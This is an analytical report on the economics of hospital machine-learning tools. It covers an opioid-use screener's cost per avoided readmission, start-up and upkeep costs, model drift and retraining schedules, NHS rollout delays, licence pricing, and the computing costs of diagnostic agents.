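The staff cost covers an average of 0.65 of a full-time post over 28 months, from October 2020 to January 2023. That is about $154,000 per full-time year, so the hospital needed few staff, but they were expensive. Training made up only 3% of the total.

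When the model estimated a patient's risk at 5% or more, an alert recommended a consultation with the hospital's addiction specialists. Afshar and colleagues compared March to October 2023, when the screener was in use, with the same months of 2021 and 2022. This before-and-after design can't separate the screener's effect from anything else that changed between those years, such as the drugs in circulation or the mix of patients.

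The study's main aim was to show that the hospital would arrange at least about as many addiction consultations with the screener as without it. The share of hospital stays with a consultation was 1.35% before and 1.51% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share in which patients received medication for opioid use disorder was 0.76% before and 0.71% after. The paper describes the screener as a scalable alternative to relying on doctors' judgement. However, doctors could still refer patients themselves while it was running, so the study compared their judgement alone with their judgement plus a screener. Showing that the hospital did no worse with the screener is a low standard for a tool that adds to its costs.

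Staff dismissed 3,789 of the 4,328 alerts, or 87.5%. The researchers report that staff dismissed 90.6% of alerts without giving a reason, but that figure appears to be the share of dismissals with no recorded reason. Both figures make the response look worse than it was, because the alert reappeared whenever someone opened the chart. The alerts came from 157 hospital stays, and in 34 of these, about one in five, somebody ordered a consultation through the alert. Before the full launch, the team surveyed clinicians who had used the alert, and all six who replied said it was helpful and did not disrupt their work.

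The screener also flagged fewer patients than its developers had expected. Earlier validation suggested 26 alerts per 1,000 patients, but the 157 flagged stays amount to about nine per 1,000. The team had excluded some patients after interviewing clinicians, which may explain part of the gap. The hospital spread a fixed cost over about a third as many flagged patients as planned.

### What it cost to avoid a readmission

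Before the screener's launch, 13.7% of patients who had an addiction consultation (63 of 460) were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 7.9% (21 of 267) afterwards. Adjusted for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the odds of readmission were 47% lower after the launch. Across the 267 patients, the difference of 5.8 percentage points amounts to an estimated 15.6 fewer readmissions.

In the eight months after launch, the hospital spent $106,100 on the screener: $101,400 on staff to support it, $2,800 on storage and computing, and $1,900 on extra counselling, other staff time and medication. The reported ICER is $6,801 per readmission avoided, which is simply $106,100 divided by 15.6. It leaves out the entire start-up cost, although the same paper itemises it. Including it changes the result considerably:

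| Costs included | Total | Cost per readmission avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months after launch | $106,100 | $6,801 |
| The same, plus eight months' share of start-up cost spread over five years | $153,500 | about $9,800 |
| The same, plus all of the start-up cost | $461,800 | about $29,600 |

Afshar and colleagues compare their figure with the average cost of a readmission in the United States, $16,300. Avoiding a readmission costs less than that at $6,801 or $9,800, but far more at $29,600.

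Which of these figures to use depends on the decision. By November 2023, the Wisconsin hospital had already spent the $355,700, so $6,801 was the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep the screener running. Another hospital deciding whether to install it would need to include the start-up cost. In that case, $29,600 is too high unless the hospital expects to abandon the screener after eight months, and $9,800 is more reasonable if the screener lasts five years and stays as effective. If each avoided readmission saves $16,300, then every eight months the screener saves about $148,000 more than it costs to run, and it repays its start-up cost in about 19 months. A second hospital might also pay less than Wisconsin did, because the model is free and the Wisconsin team has published an outline of the code that connects it.

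UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, which describes the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine*, mistakenly reports a cost of $108,800 as health care savings. The article still gives the cost per readmission avoided as $6,801 and rounds the number avoided to 16. Multiplying the two gives about $108,800, which is roughly what the hospital spent.

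A bigger problem is that the screener may not have prevented the 15.6 readmissions. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 2.1 to 27.1. With the start-up cost spread over five years, the cost per readmission avoided therefore ranges from about $5,700 to $73,000. That range accounts only for chance, not for the weaknesses of the study's design.

One such weakness is that the patients who had consultations in 2023 differed somewhat from those in earlier years. The share with a recorded alcohol problem had fallen from 32% to 22.5%, and the share with liver disease from 10.7% to 5.2%. If the patients having consultations were less sick, their readmission rate would fall even if the screener helped nobody. The researchers adjusted for a general illness score, but this may not capture everything that changed.

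It is also unclear how the screener could have had such a large effect. Only 34 of the 267 consultations came through the alert. At the earlier rate of 13.7%, those 34 patients would have had about five readmissions between them. Preventing all of them would have cost nearly $23,000 per readmission, even without the start-up cost. To prevent 15.6 readmissions, the screener must also have helped patients whose doctors ordered a consultation in the usual way. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the repeated alerts reminded staff of the addiction service. This is possible, but consultations did not become clearly more common, and the typical time from admission to ordering one rose from 8.4 to 11.7 hours.

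The readmission rate across all adult patients stayed about the same, at 13.9% before the screener and 14.0% after. In the eight months with the screener, 1,664 patients were readmitted, and 16 fewer would have lowered that number by only 1%. The hospital-wide rate could not have revealed such a small effect, so it is not evidence for or against the claimed saving.

My reading of the evidence would be wrong to treat $9,800 as an estimate of what another hospital should expect.

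 It holds only if the screener caused the whole fall in readmissions, and the study gives little reason to assume that it did.

### What other hospitals have spent

Few hospitals publish what they spend before launch, and those that do count different things:

| Tool | Start-up cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin opioid screener | $355,700 | connection to the record, computing and training, with a free model |
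| Duke dialysis-risk tool | $220,000 | development, validation and integration |
| Duke Sepsis Watch | about 8,000 staff hours | work by employees, but not by students and trainees |
| Dutch complication finder | €20,000–30,000 | the project so far, without integration into the record |

The $220,000 is Sendak and colleagues' figure for the cost of a single tool to identify patients at high risk of needing dialysis. It is lower than the Wisconsin figure even though it includes development. One likely reason is that the Duke tool used linear regression, a much simpler method than the Wisconsin neural network, which constantly needed newly processed notes.

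Sepsis Watch was a much larger undertaking. Duke planned a 12-month pilot, but the team took more than two years to launch the tool. At the average pay of the Wisconsin staff, about $74 an hour, 8,000 hours of work would cost roughly $600,000. The estimate is rough because pay differs between hospitals, and it leaves out the unpaid or separately funded work of students, medical trainees and clinical fellows. A hospital without a university's supply of trainees would have to pay for that work or do without it.

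Sepsis Watch accounts for only part of this cost, because the team built a computing platform that Duke now uses for other tools. In April 2019 the hospital's leaders launched five more machine-learning projects. There is no single correct way to divide a shared platform's cost among the tools that use it, but often the cost doesn't need to be divided. When Duke decides whether to add another tool, it should count only the cost of the additional work, because the platform is a sunk cost. A hospital deciding whether to build such a platform should compare the full cost with the expected benefits of all the tools. Charging the full cost to the first tool could make a sensible investment look bad, but a hospital could also justify a poor investment by being too optimistic about future tools.

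The Dutch project shows how cheap a tool with a limited job can be. The tool gives data managers a shortlist of records to check for complications. It doesn't warn anyone about a patient or interrupt a consultation, so the hospital did not have to redesign care on the wards. Okken and colleagues have not yet built it into the record system.

Even at this price, the tool may not pay for itself in staff time. Checking the records by hand takes about 100 hours a year, and the tool costs €10,000 a year to run. If it saved all those hours, each would have to be worth €100 to cover the running cost alone, or €140 to €160 with the start-up cost spread over five years. A stronger argument for the tool is that it may help the hospital find complications it would otherwise miss, since staff logged at most half of them correctly in the designated part of the record. Okken and colleagues expect this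 to improve care but have not measured whether it does.

### Installing tools across the NHS

One hospital's costs are a poor guide to what happens when a health service tries to install similar tools in dozens of hospitals at once. NHS England did this with its AI Diagnostic Fund, launched in 2023 to speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer and other chest conditions. The fund provided £21 million for 12 regional imaging networks. These covered 66 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) according to Ramsay and colleagues, or 64 according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*. With 66 trusts, the average is about £320,000 each.

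A team led by University College London followed the programme through 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. NHS England had expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools that December. The three networks that the team studied most closely signed their contracts in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 of the 66 were using them.

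Price was not the networks' main concern when they chose a supplier. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, report that price counted for between 20% and 50% of a tender's score and quality for between 40% and 80%. In most networks, the winning supplier ranked first on quality but lower on price, and in one case the winner ranked seventh on price. Favouring quality may have been sensible, but a network can't tell whether higher quality is worth a higher price unless it knows how much the extra quality improves patients' health, and at this stage nobody knew that.

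Buying as a network saved less work than it could have, because trusts used different systems for storing scans and managing radiology work. Suppliers often had to connect the same tool again at each trust. Trusts also had their own safety and data-protection procedures, and many could not or would not accept forms in another trust's format. One network had already moved its trusts to a common system, so it could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to make that change, which delayed its AI tools but may make the next ones cheaper to install.

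Start-up cost rises with the number of separate systems, and a national estimate based on one well-prepared hospital will be too low. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* similarly notes that each trust has to rebuild the business case because its clinical pathways differ from its neighbours'. The article also notes that fewer than half of 31 economic studies of radiology AI counted the cost of adoption.

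A delay can make a tool less cost-effective even if it adds no spending. Suppose the invented group signs a five-year contract and pays the running cost from the first day, but the tool goes live a year late. The group still spends £1.4 million, but patients gain 80 QALYs instead of 100, so the ICER rises from £14,000 to £17,500. If the running cost starts only when the tool does, and the group still gets five years of use, the delay matters much less.

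The team's later findings on cost are somewhat more reassuring. In an interview for Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the health economist Kevin Herbert called the implementation costs "quite modest" for a radiology department. Costs were lower with AI than in the period just before it, and the gain in QALYs was negligible. But Herbert also said the data on implementation costs had notable gaps, because the team had to collect them afterwards. These gaps matter more than they would for a tool that clearly helped patients, because the result depends almost entirely on costs.

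Some of the missing cost is probably staff time. Trusts often had IT specialists, data managers or even clinicians manage the project, either on top of their normal work or instead of it. Their salaries would have appeared in the accounts anyway, but the work they left undone was also a cost of the project. Using existing staff could also cost more in the end, because the lack of specialist project managers delayed the launch in some trusts.

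One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. If the invented group's supplier went bankrupt after a year, the group would have spent £600,000 for 20 QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. A five-year calculation depends on the supplier staying in business that long, which is a substantial assumption in a young market.

In June 2026 the government announced £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026). Three months earlier, UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led a randomised trial of these tools in five NHS trusts, had reported that using AI to move abnormal X-rays up the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Trusts without a working tool need a larger benefit to make one worthwhile than trusts that already have one, because the benefit must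 justify the start-up cost as well as the running cost.

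## The cost of keeping a tool accurate

An ML tool can become less accurate when the hospital around it changes, even if its software doesn't. Upkeep means detecting and correcting this loss of accuracy. It accounts for £60,000 of the invented group's £200,000 yearly running cost. It is easy to cut because a neglected tool usually keeps producing scores that look normal.

### What causes drift

The patients a tool is used on sometimes change. At Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia, the mix of emergency visits shifted in early 2022, around the time of the state's largest wave of Covid-19. Williams, Sinha and colleagues found that a computer model could nearly always distinguish visits after that point from visits in 2018–19 (*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, 2026).

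Changes in treatment can also make a model less accurate. More people in England now take statins, so a model trained on earlier patients may overstate the risk of a heart attack in people with the same age, blood pressure and smoking history as those patients.

New equipment can make a tool fail outright. The Mayo Clinic in the United States runs 17 radiology tools that it built itself, one of which outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on CT scans. This tool often failed on scans from a new type of scanner, which tended to produce larger images and thinner slices than those used to develop the tool. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, also describe a tool for MRI scans whose weekly runs dropped to zero because a type of scan had a new name in the system and the software that sends scans to the right tool no longer recognised it.

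Changes to record software can be just as disruptive. At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in notes written with an ambient scribe fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites this case in its review of the work that hospital AI creates after launch.

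Changes in records and workflow may affect a tool's accuracy more than changes in patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four tools in one large healthcare organisation. The tools' risk estimates became less reliable as more inputs were missing or late, such as vital signs not yet entered, while changes in patients' age and sex made little difference. Four tools are too few to be conclusive, and the study can't prove that the missing data caused the decline. If they did, a hospital can't leave upkeep entirely to the supplier, who may not know that a ward has started entering blood pressures an hour later.

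### When a tool's success spoils its data

A tool that works well also changes the data that the hospital later uses to judge it. If the tool flags a patient and staff treat them in time to prevent deterioration, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

In the invented example this hardly matters, because only 20 of the 400 patients caught each year avoid harm. If treatment saved 200 of the 400 instead, the records would show 300 patients who deteriorated, of whom the tool had flagged 200. Its sensitivity would appear to be 67%, although it was still 80%. A model retrained on these records would learn that patients with the same warning signs are often safe, and might stop flagging them.

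Sendak and colleagues at Duke expected this problem with Sepsis Watch. They warned that the tool may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis, and that any retraining would have to allow for this. One solution is to hide the flags for a small random group of patients and track what happens to them, but the hospital then withholds warnings it believes are useful. Otherwise, clinicians have to spend time reviewing individual cases.

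### How far accuracy has fallen

Studies of drift commonly use two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who deteriorates than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The calibration slope shows whether the scores are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means high scores are too high and low scores are too low.

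Kopanitsa's observation periods ran for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their cut-offs in that time, so the figures show what can happen without repair:

| Tool's task | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predict sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
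| Support diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predict outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slopes of the first two tools fell within months, while their AUROC barely changed. If a tool has a slope of 0.7 in a group with an average risk of 9%, and its scores are still right for an average patient, then patients with a score of 40% have a real risk of about 27%, and those with a score of 2% have a real risk of about 3%. The tool still ranks patients correctly, but the hospital would have to move its cut-off to flag patients at the same real risk as before.

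Models often do better in tests before launch than in ordinary use, even when nothing in the hospital changes. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore not be drift, and upkeep can't reverse that part because the tool was never that accurate in ordinary use.

The Perth study covers a longer period. Williams and colleagues built a model that predicts at triage whether a child will need admission, then ran it on five years of past records as if it had been in use. They added up the predicted risks for each day and compared the total with actual admissions, which averaged about 38 a day. Without retraining, the model was off by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. Its AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, so a bed manager would have noticed the growing error long before the fall in AUROC worried a statistician.

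Some models hold up much better. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts death after surgery, found only a modest loss of accuracy in live use. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), a review, mentions a model whose calibration stayed stable for about three years. The review also found that calibration commonly worsened over one to three years, but that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. A hospital therefore can't look up a normal rate of decline for its tool and has to measure the decline itself.

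### The work of upkeep

A hospital has to find out what happened to its patients before it can measure a tool's accuracy. In Kopanitsa's study, collecting these outcomes took one to three days for deterioration on a ward and two to eight weeks for a diagnosis in a clinic.

Outcomes are hardest to collect when a tool replaces a human step. If software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, radiologists no longer come across its mistakes in routine work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that they re-read a random sample. The sample could have to be large to show whether the error rate has risen. Suppose the software wrongly calls 5 in 1,000 X-rays normal. Re-reading 1,000 would turn up about five mistakes, or about ten if the error rate had doubled, but a count of seven or eight would fit either rate.

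Hospitals can also monitor cheaper signals that don't require data on patient outcomes. Staff at the Mayo Clinic get a weekly email with the number of runs for each tool, which is how they noticed that the MRI tool had stopped. The Duke team built one web page to check the links between Sepsis Watch and the patient record, and another to show daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data tended to increase before or as calibration worsened. A hospital can use such signals to decide where to look for problems, but not to work out how many patients the tool is missing.

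Once the hospital has enough outcomes, it can check calibration by comparing them with the tool's scores. If they no longer match, somebody has to find out why before changing the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) treats retraining as one option after such an investigation, not an automatic response. In the UW Health case, the remedy was a better template and more staff training. For the Mayo Clinic's MRI tool, it was a new rule for sending scans.

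Finding out why a tool fails can be slow. When the Mayo Clinic's artery tool failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one by one, but each looked different, and the team found the common cause only in an annual review. The tool had run for over an hour on some large scans before failing, so the specialists could have finished those sooner without it. The team stopped sending it such scans and developed a new model for them.

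If the model itself is at fault, the cheapest repair is to recalibrate the scores. A common method works with the odds, the risk divided by one minus the risk:

log(odds of the corrected risk) = a + b × log(odds of the old score)

The hospital estimates a and b from recent patients, and b is the calibration slope. Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't improve the AUROC. The hospital has to retrain the model on newer data to do that.

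Williams and colleagues compared schedules for retraining:

| Retraining | Average error, beds a day |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly. Retraining every two years did slightly better than retraining every year, which suggests that timing matters as well as frequency. One retraining soon after a big change may help as much as several in years with little change. The researchers propose that future systems could retrain when the error passes a set limit.

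The burden of retraining was measured in computing time, and it takes very little. One run takes about five minutes on a powerful research computer, so weekly retraining needs little more than four hours a year. Staff time costs far more. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a record of the version, a responsible person who approves it and a plan for going back to the old one, and that departments revalidate the tool when a change warrants it. If that took one working day per update, weekly retraining would use 52 days a year and monthly retraining 12. The extra 40 days would bring an improvement of 0.16 of a bed a day, which could easily be due to chance.

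Perth is also an easy case. The hospital knows within hours whether it has admitted a child, and because the model ran only on past records, it could not have influenced the decisions it was predicting.

The last step is to retire the tool, perhaps because a newer one has replaced it. The Mayo Clinic withdrew a prostate tool because a change in the clinic's computer systems had cut off its supply of scans and a similar model was available. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025, because few people used it and other systems did much the same job. They found no hospital that had published the cost of withdrawing a tool.

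The invented group can work out when to stop using the tool. Apart from upkeep, the tool costs £140,000 a year to run, so at £20,000 per QALY it must produce at least seven QALYs a year to be worth keeping. If the group doesn't maintain it and the yearly gain falls by two QALYs each year, from 20 in the first year to 8 in the seventh, the group should switch it off before the eighth, when it would produce only six.

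### What hospitals have paid

Hospitals rarely publish the cost of upkeep on its own. The Wisconsin opioid screener costs about $159,000 a year to run after launch, and the Dutch complication finder costs €10,000. Three hospitals in Taiwan paid between $1,871 and $2,464 a month (roughly $22,000 to $30,000 a year) to run a language model that drafts nurses' handover notes, but the study did not measure the work of monitoring it. All of these figures are running costs, and none separates out the money spent on keeping the tool accurate.

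Economic evaluations also provide little information about upkeep costs. Wang and Wang cite a 2026 review of 117 evaluations of medical AI, of which only 57% reported any operating costs. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026), an evaluation from South Korea, uses the developer's figure of about $890 per intensive care admission, which covers all the tool's costs without separating out upkeep. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (2025) lists what maintenance involves (technical audits, software updates and training), but for a tool that no hospital had yet put into use.

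One reason the figures are missing is that often no one is responsible for upkeep. Interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) found that most institutions monitored their tools ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored nothing, and that its first improvement was an annual check. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) points out that upkeep competes with a team's new projects. If the same people do both, upkeep doesn't appear in the accounts, and it is probably the first task they postpone when they are busy.

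The £60,000 in the invented example is therefore an assumption. It would cover very roughly half a full-time post at the Wisconsin specialists' pay.

### Upkeep as a purchase of its own

A hospital can buy a tool and then decline to maintain it, so upkeep needs its own calculation. Suppose that without upkeep the invented tool's yearly gain falls from 20 QALYs in the first year to 18, 16, 14 and 12 in the next four. Over five years, patients gain 80 QALYs instead of 100:

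| | Without upkeep | With upkeep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total extra cost | £1,100,000 | £1,400,000 | £300,000 |
| Health gained | 80 QALYs | 100 QALYs | 20 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY | £13,750 | £14,000 | £15,000 |
| Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY | £500,000 | £600,000 | £100,000 |

The group should pay for upkeep, even though the tool's overall ratio is slightly better without it (£13,750 per QALY against £14,000). The extra £300,000 buys 20 QALYs at £15,000 each, which is below the threshold, so upkeep raises the net monetary benefit by £100,000. The average ratio worsens only because these 20 QALYs cost a little more than the other 80. If the threshold were £14,500 per QALY, the group should buy the tool and skip the upkeep.

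An evaluation that leaves out the cost of upkeep but assumes that accuracy never falls also makes the tool look better than either real option, at £11,000 per QALY (£1.1 million divided by 100 QALYs). This mistake is easy to make because many evaluations treat accuracy as constant and many report no operating costs.

The case for upkeep depends on how fast the tool would decline without it. The yearly gain could drop steeply, from 20 QALYs to 12, without a complete failure of the model. This would happen if sensitivity fell from 80% to 64% and staff, tired of false alarms, acted on 37.5% of flags instead of 50%. If the yearly gain fell by one QALY each year instead of two, upkeep would save only ten QALYs, at £30,000 each. Upkeep would break even if the gain fell by 1.5 QALYs a year.

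The value of upkeep also depends on how long the group keeps the tool, because losses build up without it. Over three years, upkeep costs £180,000 and saves six QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. A group that expects to replace its tool after three years might reasonably spend less on upkeep.

These sums assume a gradual decline, but monitoring is more valuable when the decline is sudden. Suppose a change in the record system halves the tool's benefit overnight, so that patients lose health worth about £16,700 a month. An annual check would find the fault after six months on average, by which time patients would have lost five QALYs, worth £100,000. A weekly check would avoid nearly all of that loss if somebody had time to fix the fault. One such fault every five years would justify spending up to about £20,000 a year on frequent checks, even for an otherwise stable tool.

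### Why small hospitals need to share

Upkeep costs about the same for a group with 5,000 admissions a year as for one with 20,000, but in the smaller group it protects a quarter as many patients. Suppose the smaller group pays less for the tool but still needs £60,000 of upkeep a year. Over five years, upkeep would cost £300,000 and save five QALYs. That is £60,000 per QALY, three times the £20,000 threshold. To meet the threshold, the group could spend at most £20,000 a year on upkeep.

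A small hospital also takes longer to detect a drop in accuracy. The larger group has about 125 deteriorating patients every three months, which is just about enough to show that sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 72%. The smaller group needs a year to see as many, during which its patients would be relying on a less sensitive tool.

Sharing the work would help with both problems. A joint service could collect and compare results from many hospitals and test each new version once. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) is a feasibility study of such a service for radiology tools. According to the study, current monitoring methods usually fit one workflow, which makes them hard to extend to a whole health system.

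Some of the work has to stay local, because staff at a joint service can see that one hospital's results have fallen but may not know that the hospital has renamed its scans. Suppose hospitals can share £45,000 of the £60,000 annual cost, and each group has to pay the remaining £15,000 itself. If four small groups share, each pays £26,250 a year, which is still too much. Nine groups would have to share to bring the cost down to £20,000 each.

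### Rules on changes and monitoring

Regulation affects the cost of upkeep and whether a hospital can choose to go without it. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

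The manufacturer pays to prepare such a plan before knowing whether the tool will drift, and then pays only to make and test each update. Filing a new application for every update would hardly be practical for a model that needs retraining every month, like the one in Perth. But the plan might cost more than it saves if a tool needs only one update in five years.

The plan also doesn't specify when a tool needs changing. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (2026), the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift. Hospitals and suppliers have to decide how much checking is enough, so two quotes for "monitoring" may cover very different amounts of work.

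The UK is moving towards rules that cover a tool's whole life. In September 2026, a national commission published 44 recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. The *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), accepted all of them on 6 October. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government plans to rely less on one-off approval and more on continuous monitoring of tools in use. Also on 6 October, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme that tests new ways of regulating these tools. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after launch and managing them safely throughout their lifetime, according to the Health Research Authority's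 *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

The effect on hospitals' costs will depend on who has to do the monitoring. If the duty falls on suppliers, they will probably recover the cost through the licence fee, and an economist should not count it again as the hospital's own upkeep. Hospitals would still have to supply the outcome data. A strict duty would also stop hospitals from running a tool without upkeep. That would make no difference to the invented group, which should pay for upkeep anyway. The smaller group would have to find others to share the work, spend £60,000 a year to protect one QALY a year, or give up the tool.

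## Licence prices, patient numbers and the value of staff time

Upkeep costs a small hospital about as much as a large one. The tool's price may also be similar for both, depending on how the seller charges.

### How sellers charge

| Tool | Basis of the charge | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| CaRi-Heart | each scan | £300 to £700, the range its researchers tested |
| Intensive care tool in South Korea | each admission | about $890, covering all the tool's costs |
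| Commercial AI scribes | each doctor, monthly | $99 to more than $600 |
| Doximity's AI scribe | none | free to US clinicians |
| Dutch complication finder | run in-house | €10,000 a year |

A hospital that pays per use spends nothing on a tool its staff ignore, but a subscription costs the same however often they use it, so the price per use rises as use falls. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), doctors who had a scribe used it in about 30% of visits, or roughly 50 visits a month each. At the subscription prices in the table, each note would cost between $2 and $12. If the doctors had used the scribe in every visit, the range would have been about 65 cents to $4.

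Those subscription prices come from *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, which presents a scribe that a health system can run itself. An in-house scribe has no subscription fee, but someone has to maintain it. If that takes one full-time specialist, paid at the same rate as the Wisconsin opioid screener's team, it would cost about $154,000 a year. The hospital would then need about 130 doctors for the in-house scribe to cost less than a $99 monthly subscription, but only 22 for it to cost less than a $600 one. Computing costs would raise both numbers.

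### How many patients a tool needs

In the invented example, the five-year cost is £1.4 million and each admission yields 0.001 QALY. If only the number of admissions changes, the results are as follows:

| Admissions a year | Cost per admission | QALYs over five years | ICER | Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | £56 | 25 | £56,000 | −£900,000 |
| 10,000 | £28 | 50 | £28,000 | −£400,000 |
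| 14,000 | £20 | 70 | £20,000 | £0 |
| 20,000 | £14 | 100 | £14,000 | £600,000 |
| 40,000 | £7 | 200 | £7,000 | £2,600,000 |

The same software, equally accurate and equally well used, is a bargain for one hospital group and a poor buy for another. The general formula for the smallest worthwhile number is:

break-even admissions a year = total cost ÷ (years × QALYs per admission × threshold)

Here that is £1,400,000 ÷ (5 × 0.001 × £20,000), or 14,000.

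A seller can reduce costs for small hospitals by charging per admission, but the saving cannot exceed the licence fee. Suppose the yearly running cost of £200,000 consists of £100,000 for the licence, £60,000 for upkeep, £30,000 for support staff and £10,000 for computing. For the group with 20,000 admissions, the licence costs £5 per admission. If the group with 5,000 admissions paid the same rate instead of a flat £100,000, its ICER would fall from £56,000 to £41,000. Even with a free licence, the ICER would be £36,000, because everything else costs £900,000 over five years and patients gain only 25 QALYs. No discount on the licence will be enough, so a health service that wants the tool in small hospitals has to make it cheaper to install and maintain.

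### The highest justified price

The net monetary benefit also tells a buyer how much more it could afford to pay. Setting it to zero and solving for the price gives:

highest justified price per patient = (QALYs gained per patient × threshold) − all other extra costs per patient

For the group with 20,000 admissions, the health gain is worth £20 per admission and everything except the licence costs £9. The group could therefore pay up to £11 per admission for the licence, £6 more than it pays now. Over five years, that £6 per admission totals £600,000, which is the entire net monetary benefit.

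If the seller charges the full £11, it keeps that £600,000. The group's patients still gain 100 QALYs, but the £2 million that the group now spends would have produced 100 QALYs elsewhere, so patients as a whole gain nothing. At the original price, they gained a net 30 QALYs. Letting the seller keep part of this gain has some merit, because the prospect of profit persuades companies to develop useful tools. But a buyer has several reasons not to pay the highest justified price.

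The first is uncertainty about the benefit. If the gain turns out to be 0.0009 QALY per admission instead of 0.001, a group that pays £11 loses £200,000 over five years.

Part of the benefit also comes from the hospital's own work. If the group got clinicians to act on 75% of the flags instead of 50%, the extra 10 QALYs a year would raise the highest justified price by £10 per admission, even though the software had not changed. A seller who charged that much would take the value of the nurses' and doctors' extra work, leaving the group little reason to encourage it.

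Competition may push the price down anyway. If another company offers an equally good tool for a total of £12 per admission, the buyer should not pay £14 or £20 for this one. Dai and colleagues see Doximity's free scribe as a sign that basic transcription is becoming a commodity, and they advise health systems to compare expensive scribes with cheap ones. When a free scribe is available, the value of a paid one is only the extra benefit it provides.

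### Cheaper computing leaves most of the bill in place

Running a model is often a small part of the cost of using it. In the eight months after the Wisconsin screener's launch, storage and computing made up less than 3% of what the hospital spent on it.

Newer systems can be remarkably cheap to run. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions. The system decides which examinations and tests to request and then chooses a diagnosis. Instead of writing out its reasoning, its model gives a probability for each option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The researchers compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning as text, using three different language models:

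| System | Cost of 546 work-ups | Cost of one | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | $1.31 | $0.0024 | 86.5% |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | $20.50 | $0.0376 | 86.1% |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | $69.10 | $0.1266 | 89.9% |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | $79.70 | $0.1460 | 91.7% |

The most expensive system costs 61 times as much as the cheapest, but the difference is only $78 for all 546 patients. It gets about 28 more diagnoses right, at less than $3 extra for each. A hospital choosing between the two should care far more about accuracy, speed and how easily doctors can check the reasoning than about the computing bill. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient, against 100 seconds for MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5. The dollar figures are based on list prices for access to the models and exclude the cost of connecting a system to live records or having clinicians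 supervise it.

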